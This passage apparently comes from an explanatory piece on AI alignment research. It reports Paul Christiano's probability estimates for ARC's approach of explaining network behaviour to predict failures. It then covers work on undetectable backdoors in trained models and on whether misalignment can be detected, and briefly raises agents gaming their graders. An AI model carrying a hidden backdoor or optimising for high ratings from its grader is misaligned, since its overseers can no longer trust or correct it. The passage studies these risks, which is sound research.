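Christiano is nevertheless among the more hopeful. He hopes ARC can use explanations of how networks work to predict failures, and then train systems against those predictions. This requires every surprising result of a computation to have a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by gradient descent, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

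One reader of his post thought even these odds for existing methods were too optimistic. The reader considered research on detecting misalignment immature and asked which existing technique had any chance of working on more capable systems.

Backdoor theorists are pessimistic about detection in particular. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results decisive against current ways of holding an outside trainer accountable. They recommend work on defences that do not rely on detection, such as a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with honest random numbers. Such a proof would not help the care robot, because its engineers trained it honestly. Tramèr concludes instead that detection and robust classification will probably advance together or not at all. Turner would avoid the contest between actor and grader by building agents that do not search for high ratings.

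Christiano thinks ARC's second bet is specific enough to fail visibly. If it is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
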